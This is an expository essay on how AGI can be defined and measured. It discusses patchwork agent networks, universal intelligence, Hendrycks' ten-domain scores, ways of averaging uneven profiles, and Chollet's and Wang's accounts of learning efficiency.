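Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, updated the idea for AI agents, which are models in harnesses that let them take actions and use tools. Their "patchwork" hypothesis is that general capability may first appear across a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. They cite Drexler as a forerunner. They are particularly concerned that such a network could become generally capable without anyone planning it, and that people might not notice at first.

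In such a network, agents pass each task to whichever agent has the most skill or the best tools for it. If no agent is good enough, they break the task down, reframe it or work on it together. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that no member of the network could produce alone. One agent coordinates the work. A second finds market news and company filings, a third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results into a summary.

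They expect economic incentives to encourage this arrangement. The most advanced models cost too much for most jobs, so there is demand for cheaper specialists. The software around a model can also make an agent better in one field and worse in others, so agents may specialise even if their underlying models are similar. Shared communication protocols let agents find and call on each other. General capability might build up slowly as agents gain skills, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better way to distribute work among them.

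Tomašev and colleagues propose recognising a patchwork AGI by checking whether a network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to count as general intelligence. The test is sensible but hard to apply, because it requires trying each member alone with comparable time and tools. In their own example, four agents produce a report together, but one agent with the search tool, the document parser and the ability to run code might be able to write the whole report. In that case, the four agents would have divided up the tools without creating any new ability.

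People could also be part of the network. Tomašev and colleagues concede that including them arguably makes patchwork AGI trivial, since a system with a capable human in it can easily do what humans do. But they would still count such a network as AGI, in a weaker sense, if the network set the objectives and gave people only narrow or physical tasks.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that the agents may also be copies of a single base model. A thousand copies of one broad model share the same weights, so they meet the one-model condition even though they work as a network. The patchwork hypothesis conflicts with that condition only when the network must combine different models to be general.

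### The bundle and the equipped model

Suppose a user asks the bundle whether a set of building plans complies with a contract. One specialist reads contracts and another reads technical drawings, but none does both. The program in front of them passes each request to a single specialist, so the contract specialist never sees the drawings. The bundle also cannot make a new specialist; its developers have to do that. Even those who favour assemblies would not count the bundle as a general intelligence as it stands. It fails the patchwork test, which requires an assembly to do something that its best part for the job could not do alone, and it lacks the development services that make Drexler's collection comprehensive.

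Its developers could improve it by adding a coordinator that splits up requests. The drawing specialist might list the dimensions of every room, and the contract specialist could compare them with the agreed figures. This works as long as the coordinator requests the right information. If the problem is a door that opens onto a staircase, and the coordinator hasn't requested information about doors, the contract specialist will never receive it. If development were also automated, the system could train a new specialist to check plans against contracts, but something would first have to detect the need for one.

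Drexler argues that what one part of such a system learns can benefit the others, because a service trained in one setting is available wherever similar tasks arise. For instance, a driving system trained only on roads will rarely see a child run after a ball, which is common on playgrounds. If the car can consult a separate model of human behaviour that has learned from playgrounds, it can benefit from that experience. This is transfer, but it requires the services to be connected and the car to use the connection at the right moment. Joint training needs no such connection, though it also exposes each task to harmful transfer from the others.

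Adding a coordinator and automated development would not turn the bundle into one model. But if the improved bundle could take on any task a person can and learn new ones as easily, the single-model definition would exclude it only because of how its developers built it. Drexler would call it general, which seems an accurate description of its abilities.

The equipped model is in a better position because it can still attempt a task that none of its tools suits, or write a program to help. Writing such a program is a small-scale version of Drexler's development service. What the model learned on Monday about the company's filing system can also help with any later task, because the same network reads all the notes. This only works if the harness finds the right note and it fits in the input. Notes are also better for facts and instructions than for skills that take practice, such as recognising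 a faint pattern in an X-ray.

A model with tools still counts as one model if it supplies the general ability and the tools only help. Evaluators can check this by removing a tool and seeing which abilities are lost. Without a calculator, the model may still set up the right sum but get the answer wrong. If it relies on a second model to describe every image, it can't interpret images without that model, so any credit for understanding them belongs to the whole system. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that harnesses need the same check. This division of credit would matter much less to Drexler, because he asks only what services the whole system can provide. Tomašev and colleagues would probably regard a single model with tools as one member of a patchwork.

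### The Navier–Stokes proof

A mathematical result from September 2026 shows why it matters which system gets the credit. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians could not determine whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that such a breakdown is possible, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

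Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the Navier-Stokes problem as solved, though "not without controversy". In the week of the announcement, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that by 22 September mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its dense 166 pages. Their opinion is good evidence that the proof works, but it is not formal acceptance by the institute. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

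The AGI Society pointed out that OpenAI credited the proof to a more capable internal model and had used GPT-6 Astra only to formalise and verify it. The proof therefore shows at most that Astra can help turn an existing proof into a form that a computer can check, which is a different and probably easier task than solving problems of this kind. People could easily have taken the proof as evidence that Astra was an AGI, because the announcement came within days of claims that it was.

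Crediting the internal model alone also leaves out the role of the many agents involved. International Business Times reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. A group of nearly 100 agents had earlier spent about 50 hours on a related problem. OpenAI refers to the internal model in the singular, so the agents were probably many copies of one model. If so, the network that produced the proof also meets the one-model condition. It would pass the patchwork test on this problem only if a single copy could not have found the proof with more time, and the reported figures do not show whether one could have.

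### Human minds also have parts and tools

People who favour assemblies can reply that the human mind is also an assembly, so it would seem unfair to demand more unity from a machine than from a person. The brain has specialised regions, and Drexler estimates that those for vision take up about a fifth of it. Different tasks activate different parts of the brain, which he compares to a mixture-of-experts model. People also rely on notebooks and calculators, and their greatest achievements usually depend on organisations whose members do different jobs.

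The comparison with the brain barely weakens the one-model condition, which already allows specialised parts within a single network. The brain's regions develop together and constantly exchange signals, so they resemble a mixture-of-experts model more than a bundle. The comparison with tools supports counting a model equipped with tools. A woman who looks up a phone number in her notebook still knows whom to call and why. But no part of the bundle has that kind of understanding, since the program that receives requests only passes them along.

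Organisations are a more serious challenge to the single-model requirement. A company's employees trained separately, yet together they solve problems that none of them could solve alone, and the company can hire or train someone when it lacks a skill. If a network of AI systems did the same across every field, it would be unreasonable to deny that it had general capability. The possibility of such a network is enough to make "one model" too strict as a requirement for general capability. However, companies are poor evidence that narrow systems alone could form one, because their employees are already generally intelligent. An accountant can follow a conversation about engineering, notice a problem outside her job and learn a new role. A broad model somewhere in the system may still be necessary in practice.

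## How broad a model must be

People mean at least three things when they call a model broad. They may mean that it can do a long list of known tasks, that it can handle tasks nobody prepared it for, or that it matches the range of a human mind. A model can be broad in one of these ways and narrow in another.

The bundle can do a thousand known tasks, more than most people could manage, but it can't do any others. The quick learner can do almost nothing at first, but it can learn any task from a few examples. The frozen model can do a great many tasks and attempt plenty that its developers never thought of. It still falls short of the human range because by Friday it has lost everything it was told on Monday. The equipped model can fill part of that gap with its notes. The specialist is the only one that is narrow both in what it can do and in what it can learn.

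Covering known tasks is the easiest kind of breadth to check and the least informative. The number of tasks depends on what counts as one, since translating from any one of a hundred languages into any other could be one task or 9,900. Developers can also add tasks indefinitely, as the bundle shows. Researchers have therefore put more effort into measuring the other two kinds.

### Performance in every computable environment

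Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define breadth without using people as the standard. (Legg is the researcher who suggested the name AGI.) They started from definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and reduced them to one idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers those actions with observations and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. Chess, for example, can be an environment that pays a reward for winning. Their measure is

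$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi,\mu)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, represented by the rule it uses to pick its next action from everything that has happened so far. $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V(\pi,\mu)$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

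The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ sets the weight of each environment, and each extra bit in $K(\mu)$ halves that weight. Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simple ones more weight to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests do the same. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

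Two toy environments show how strongly simplicity counts. One is a game described by Legg and Hutter, in which the agent has two buttons and earns a reward whenever it switches between them, and the other is chess. If the shortest programs for them were 10 and 30 bits long (a real chess program would need far more), the button game would have a weight of $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand, and chess $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion. An agent that plays perfect chess but always presses the same button would then score about 0.000000001 across the two. An agent that loses every game of chess but earns half the possible reward from the buttons would score about 0.0005, roughly 500,000 times as much.

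Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue very low, below a crude program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, because that program can pick up simple patterns in almost any environment. The ranking reflects how well a system handles tasks it was not prepared for. If the rules of chess had changed, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers reworked it.

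The measure is a much worse fit for the range of work people do. Practising law or running a hospital ward would take a very long program to describe, so such work hardly affects the total. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly. To find $K(\mu)$, a researcher would have to run every program shorter than the best one found so far and check whether any describes the same environment. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones. A program that is still running might eventually give the right answer, so the researcher can show that an environment is no more complex than some figure but cannot, in general, show that the figure is the lowest possible. *Measuring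 Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists incomputability as one of the measure's two major limitations, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

The answer also depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess would be among the simplest environments. Changing the language can change the weights only by a limited factor, but that may be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and reasonably simple languages, though they admit they have no elegant solution.

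They respond to the criticism that $\Upsilon$ is impractical by saying that a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, even though they can only check for some patterns. A practical test could likewise sample many environments and replace the measure of complexity with a computable one that takes running time into account. This is a fair defence of $\Upsilon$ as a definition, but anyone who wants to know how broad a particular model is needs a separate test.

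### Ten domains of human ability

*A Definition of AGI* takes people as the standard. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published it in October 2025 with 32 co-authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Kevin McGrew. It uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by giving people varied tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

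Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad domains, weighted each at 10%, and divided that 10% among narrower abilities. A model with a total of 100% counts as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
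| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's results are jagged, meaning it is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. It got full marks for mathematics, including calculus, but none for musical judgement, such as saying which of two notes is higher, or for visual reasoning, such as recognising a rotated shape.

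Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because they keep nothing from one session to the next. The questions are easy for people, such as recalling the name of someone the model met yesterday, summarising the ending of a draft novel it read that day, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. Developers often work around the missing memory by putting long histories into the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a "capability contortion", in which a strength hides a weakness. They argue that it is expensive and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

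Memory storage could equally well belong under efficient learning, the third condition, which the single-model definition lists separately from breadth. Leaving it out would raise GPT-5's average to only 63% across the other nine domains, so the model's breadth was incomplete either way.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) consider most of the remaining gaps to be ordinary engineering problems. They think the exception, memory storage, needs a breakthrough, though perhaps only one on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja, who also worked on the original paper, estimated a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

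In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so they don't show what later models such as GPT-6 Astra can do.

According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities from McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. They also set the bar above the ordinary human range. They explain that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain, which is more than a college degree implies, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short. Handling unfamiliar problems falls mainly under on-the-spot reasoning, so it accounts for only about a tenth of the total score.

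### Whether human tests work on machines

A test that measures an ability in people may measure something else in a machine, a worry Legg and Hutter raised in 2007. People who give intelligence tests assume that the test-taker isn't a collection of separate programs, each written for one type of question. A computer could be such a collection, as the bundle is, and get a respectable score while being nearly useless at anything else. Melanie Mitchell similarly warns in Scientific American that a machine that does well on the bar exam or another standardised test may be unable to do what a person with the same score could do.

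Psychologists have a name for the property that such comparisons need. They call it measurement invariance, and a standard way to express it starts from a simple model of a test question:

$$X_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

$X_i$ is the score on question $i$, and $\xi$ is the hidden ability the test is meant to measure. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the score depends on that ability, $\tau_i$ is the baseline score, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. In its strong form, invariance requires these relationships to be the same for people and language models. If $\lambda_i$ is large for people but close to zero for language models, a high score is evidence of the ability only in people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues against reading a model's score as a sign of the human trait before checking for invariance.

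There is good evidence that invariance can fail. Meyer and colleagues (*GYROval*, 2026) gave 29 psychological instruments to 56 language models. Many such questionnaires include reversed items, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one usually disagree with the other, and in people the correlations between the two kinds of item ranged from −0.69 to −0.82. In the models they ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, which suggests that a model inclined to agree with a statement would also agree with its opposite. This is a serious problem for personality questionnaires but less so for ability tests, because a habit of agreeing doesn't help with solving an equation.

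The best example for ability tests comes from Khoja and Hiscott, who gave leading models Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. The models did worse than most people when they saw the pictures, but they scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when the same puzzles were described in words. Most people can see the shapes without effort, so their scores depend mainly on reasoning. The models' scores evidently depended heavily on vision, so a low score didn't necessarily mean that a model reasoned poorly.

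Hendrycks and colleagues have partial answers. They specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so that evaluators can use the best tests available at the time, and they recommend rewording questions in case a model has trained on them. These precautions help against memorised answers, but they don't show that the ten domains divide up a machine's abilities as they do a person's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory of human abilities has an independent scientific basis, but that adapting the tests to machines and choosing the weights were new decisions, which the evidence for the theory doesn't automatically support.

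The scores are still informative if people read them more modestly. A zero for memory storage shows that a model could not do the tasks under that heading, whatever the psychological explanation. It is riskier to infer from a high score that the model has everything that usually accompanies such a score in a person.

### Adding up an uneven profile

If a model scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, its arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, is 0% because one score is zero. The choice of mean therefore determines whether the model is rated as nearly an AGI or as having made no progress towards one.

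Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is too generous because it lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. He points out that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable strictness $p$:

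$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$ and $n$ is the number of domains. Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean, letting $p$ approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and setting $p = -1$ gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. If nine of ten scores are perfect, the results depend on the tenth as follows.

| Score in the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
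|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

The strict averages are extremely sensitive near zero. Going from 0% to 1% in one domain lifts the geometric mean by 63 percentage points, although hardly anyone would notice the difference in use. Fourati avoids the problem by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, and this is the only reason he can report a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the exact value is zero. If he had made that number a thousand times smaller, the 16% would have fallen to about 8%. His preferred measure averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, and it gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. (He worked from a slightly earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.)

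Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities that could easily be close by coincidence.

A more serious problem is that a strict average can give absurd results for people. A completely blind woman would score zero for visual processing, making her geometric mean zero, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the domains, because with enough subdivisions almost anyone would score zero somewhere. When Fourati takes a weighted geometric mean of the narrower abilities within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score in that domain falls from 70% to 19%, because it scored zero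 on working out an unstated rule from feedback.

The choice of average matters less for deciding whether a model is an AGI than for measuring how close it is. If all ten scores are 100%, every average is 100%. A high threshold on the arithmetic mean alone also rules out serious gaps. A model that averages 95% must score at least 50% in every domain, because even with perfect scores in nine, it needs 50% in the tenth. At lower totals, the average can hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a model that has a total of 90% but no memory storage, which would leave it with a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total, which is the better solution because readers can then see which abilities are missing and decide how much they matter.

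### Whether any intelligence is general

Some researchers object to the idea of a broadly capable intelligence. Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", and she called AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan". She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can work against each other, as they do in small children. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan adds that intelligence tests capture what a culture values at the time. Ordinary schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which would have been unimaginable a few hundred years ago, but this doesn't show that today's children are more intelligent. If he is right, the range of a human mind is not a fixed standard.

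A mathematical version of the objection relies on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, these state that all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. There are eight possible strings. For each opening pair, one string continues with 0 and one with 1, so if all eight are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time. A method can do better only if some strings are more likely than others and the method suits the likely ones.

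Legg and Hutter replied that the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to their measure, because it gives simple environments more weight. Real problems, such as those in medicine, cookery and law, also have regularities, so they are nothing like a random draw from all possible problems. A learner that exploits those regularities can do well at many of them. The theorems rule out an intelligence that excels at every conceivable problem, including predicting strings with no pattern, but they leave open how broad an intelligence can be in a world like ours.

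Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, press the objection furthest in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that people seem general only to themselves, because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Evolution made us good at what survival required, such as walking and recognising objects, and poor at much else, so human abilities are jagged too. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the best chess player in history but plays far worse than a good chess program, which is no longer particularly difficult to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

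Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which they define as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. They measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills, which is close to Chollet's account of intelligence. They do not expect a single model to achieve it, and they favour a variety of specialised systems, combined where necessary.

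Goldfeder and colleagues' definition of SAI leaves "useful" undefined, although which tasks count depends on it. They also criticise other definitions for aiming at an unrealistic range of tasks, yet "any task humans can do" is already an enormous range. SAI drops the word "general" but still requires breadth in what a system can learn, rather than in what it can already do.

### LeCun and Hassabis

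Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied publicly in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in all computable environments. He called the brain "extremely general" and argued that, like a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, it could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

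Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither universal intelligence nor the kind that Hassabis describes. Even if the brain resembles a Turing machine in principle, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Simple counting supports this. A rule that answers yes or no for every combination of 50 yes-or-no inputs covers about a million billion cases. Most such rules have no pattern, so one can be learned only by memorising its whole table of answers, which would fill about 140 terabytes.

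The two sides use "general" differently. LeCun and his co-authors mean able to do, or learn to do, any possible task well with limited resources. Nothing is general in that sense, so they are right that people aren't. Hassabis means able to learn any computable task with unlimited resources. People may well be general in that sense, but it is a low bar in practice, because it includes tasks that would take someone a million years to learn. An old laptop, which nobody would call intelligent, can also carry out any computation given the right program and enough memory.

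Neither sense fits the single-model definition, which concerns what a real model can do with the time and memory it has. Hassabis uses a more practical sense when he defines AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues quote him as describing a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. They call this inconsistent because a definition limited to human tasks isn't truly general, but that is an objection to the word "general". A general practitioner can't treat every disease, but her title still usefully distinguishes her from a heart surgeon.

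Their argument about limited resources has more substance. They say that a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably do each job worse than a specialist, just as Gato played Atari games worse than a network of the same size trained only on Atari. They make an exception for a system that specialises internally, for example by sending different inputs to different parts of itself. But a mixture-of-experts model does this and still counts as one model. A model can also be broadly capable without beating every specialist, just as a well-educated adult can be without beating Magnus Carlsen at chess.

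A reasonable standard would be competence at most kinds of mental work that people do, including unfamiliar problems, within ordinary limits of time and memory. By that standard, GPT-5 could do a wide range of work but had several large gaps. A bundle of specialist models would fail the standard, however many specialists its developers added, unless it could also handle a task they had not foreseen.

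## What it means to learn efficiently

Handling an unforeseen task usually requires some learning on the spot. A high test score is poor evidence that a system can do this, because the score can be the same whether developers programmed the skill by hand, trained the system on millions of examples, or showed it only a handful. Several researchers therefore define intelligence as the ability to acquire skills, rather than as the skills a system already has.

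### Skill and its rate of growth

In people, skill and speed of learning usually go together, but Pei Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, explains why this connection doesn't hold for machines. He writes $S(t)$ for a system's skill at time $t$ and $S'(t)$ for the rate at which that skill grows. Children start out with roughly similar abilities, so if two ten-year-olds have had the same schooling and one is far ahead in arithmetic, she has probably learned faster. Early intelligence tests relied on this when they divided a child's "mental age" by her actual age. But a pocket calculator does arithmetic perfectly on its first day and never improves, so its $S(t)$ is high even though its $S'(t)$ is zero.

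Ordinary machine learning falls in between, because $S'(t)$ is positive during training and drops to zero when training ends. Wang prefers to call $S(t)$ "skill" or "expertise" and reserve "intelligence" for the ability to keep gaining it.

ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, adds that developers can use unlimited training data to make a system more skilled, and that this hides how well the system generalises. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

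In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's work, one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of it. The doubt is reasonable, since a retired surgeon may be slow to learn new software and still be the best person to ask about a difficult operation. The single-model definition requires broad skill as well as efficient learning, so it doesn't reduce intelligence to either one.

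### Chollet's formula

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it started with, what it learned from, and how far the task goes beyond its training examples. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

$$I = \underset{T}{\text{average}}\left[\, w_T\, s_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

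The average covers every task $T$ in the range, and $w_T$ is how much weight the task gets for its importance. A curriculum $C$ is a series of examples or trials that brings the system to the required skill, and $p_C$ is the probability of that curriculum.

Chollet defines most of the other terms with Kolmogorov complexity, the measure of program length that Legg and Hutter also used. Let $Q$ be the shortest program that does the task well enough, $K(Q)$ its length, and $K(Q \mid x)$ the number of additional bits needed to specify $Q$ given $x$.

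- **Skill**, $s_T$, is the score on the task that counts as success.
- **Priors**, $P_T$, are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts. If $A_0$ is the system at that point, $P_T = [K(Q) - K(Q \mid A_0)] / K(Q)$.
- **Experience**, $E_{T,C}$, is the relevant new information that the system meets during training. At each step $t$ this is $K(Q \mid A_t) - K(Q \mid A_t, d_t)$, where $A_t$ is the system at that moment and $d_t$ is the latest example. Chollet adds up the steps and divides by $K(Q)$.
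- **Generalisation difficulty**, $G_{T,C}$, is the share of the solution still missing from the starting system and from $R_C$, the simplest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. It equals $K(Q \mid R_C, A_0) / K(Q)$, and it is high when a shortcut that works in training fails in the test.

Suppose a depot sorts parcels by an unusual rule, and the shortest program for the rule is 100 bits long. Three systems score 0.9 on parcels they have not sorted before. System X needs 10 examples to reach that score, and system Y needs 10,000. System Z had the answers to the test in its training data. For simplicity, the task has a weight of 1 and each system has only one possible curriculum.

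| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (10 examples) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Y (10,000 examples) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.005 |
| Z (saw the answers) | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

X's ten examples each supply 5 bits of relevant information, for a total of 50 bits, half the length of the solution. Y's examples average only half a bit each, but there are enough of them to supply 5,000 bits. This total can exceed the solution's 100 bits because information that Y fails to learn counts as new again when the next example repeats it. By this measure, X is therefore more than 80 times as intelligent as Y on this task, even though they have the same score.

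Z scores zero because it contained the whole solution from the start and had nothing to generalise. Counting its earlier training as experience would not raise the score, because a program that fits the training data would then already pass the test.

The figures are invented, and nobody could calculate real ones exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. Even a rough estimate requires knowing what a system trained on, so an outsider without access to the training data may be unable to tell a system like X from one like Z.

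### Limited resources and the artificial scientist

Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources" for the problems it faces. Such a system is finite, with limited speed and memory. It works in real time, so a new task may arrive at any moment and a correct answer may come too late to be useful. It is also open, meaning that nobody restricts what it may be told or asked to do. Under this definition, a program that has a perfect procedure and all the time it needs is only computing. Wang therefore considers the opposite of intelligence to be an ability that never changes, rather than failure at every task.

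Wang also counts an attempt to adapt as adaptation, whether or not it succeeds. A shopkeeper who orders extra umbrellas after three wet summers has adapted to her experience, even if the fourth summer is dry. A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would be closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. The single-model definition needs this correction because a model that constantly adjusted itself without ever improving would be adaptive in Wang's sense but would not be learning efficiently.

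In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) builds on Wang and calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and some that the other can't. Bennett defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. This "artificial scientist" would have to set priorities, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge with using it.

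Bennett's notion of adaptability includes energy as well as samples. Suppose two systems both learn the parcel rule from ten examples, but one uses a laptop for a minute and the other a data centre for a day. Chollet's formula can give them the same result, while Bennett would consider the first more adaptable. The difference matters because computing power can sometimes take the place of examples. A system might generate billions of possible rules and test each against the same ten parcels, which would be sample-efficient but use a lot of energy.

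Bennett also criticises Chollet, along with Legg and Hutter, for measuring software by itself. Whether a program succeeds depends on the hardware that runs it and the environment it acts in, and its complexity depends on the language used to describe it. This objection is sound against treating Chollet's formula as an objective number, but it is weaker against comparing X and Y, since anyone can run both on the same machine and count the examples.

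For the single-model definition, sample efficiency seems a better requirement than energy efficiency, though energy use should also be reported. A model that could learn a trade from three demonstrations would be a remarkable learner even if its electricity costs made it impractical to use.

### Three places where learning can happen

A model can learn during its original training, within its current input, or through lasting changes after deployment. In original training, developers adjust the model's weights, and every user gets the result. Learning within the current input does not change the weights and lasts only while the material stays in the input. Continual learning concerns lasting changes after deployment, where a system acquires new skills and knowledge without losing old ones.

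The last of these is the least developed. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), developers rarely, if ever, update the weights of an agent's underlying model after deployment. Each update requires training equipment and a new round of evaluation and safety checks. It may also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older abilities that can happen when later training includes only new tasks.

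An alternative that takes less compute is to leave the weights alone and store what the agent learns in an external memory, as the equipped model does. Such an agent can improve at its tasks from simple reports of success or failure. But *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) distinguishes this assisted performance from competence that doesn't depend on the context. A frozen model can reason about a stored note, but it has the new ability only while the harness supplies the note. The paper compares these memories to filing systems, which it considers often very useful, and recommends adding a separate, controlled way for experience to change what the model itself has learned. *Position* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, similarly argues for combining learning in the input with learning in the weights.

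### How in-context learning works

Suppose a user types a list in an invented code, "red = 4, blue = 7, red =", and the model continues with 4. It can't have memorised the code in training. The attention layers let the calculation at the last token use the earlier "red" and the number that followed it. The feed-forward layers then process the result, and the model assigns a high probability to 4. Longer lists let it pick up more complicated patterns in the same way, without any change to its weights.

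Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that the effect is mathematically the same as a temporary change of weights. Let $a$ be the output of an attention layer at the last token when the examples are absent, and $a + \delta$ the output when they are present. The next layer multiplies this by a table of weights, $W$. For any $a$ that isn't zero,

$$W(a + \delta) = (W + \Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{a \cdot a}$$

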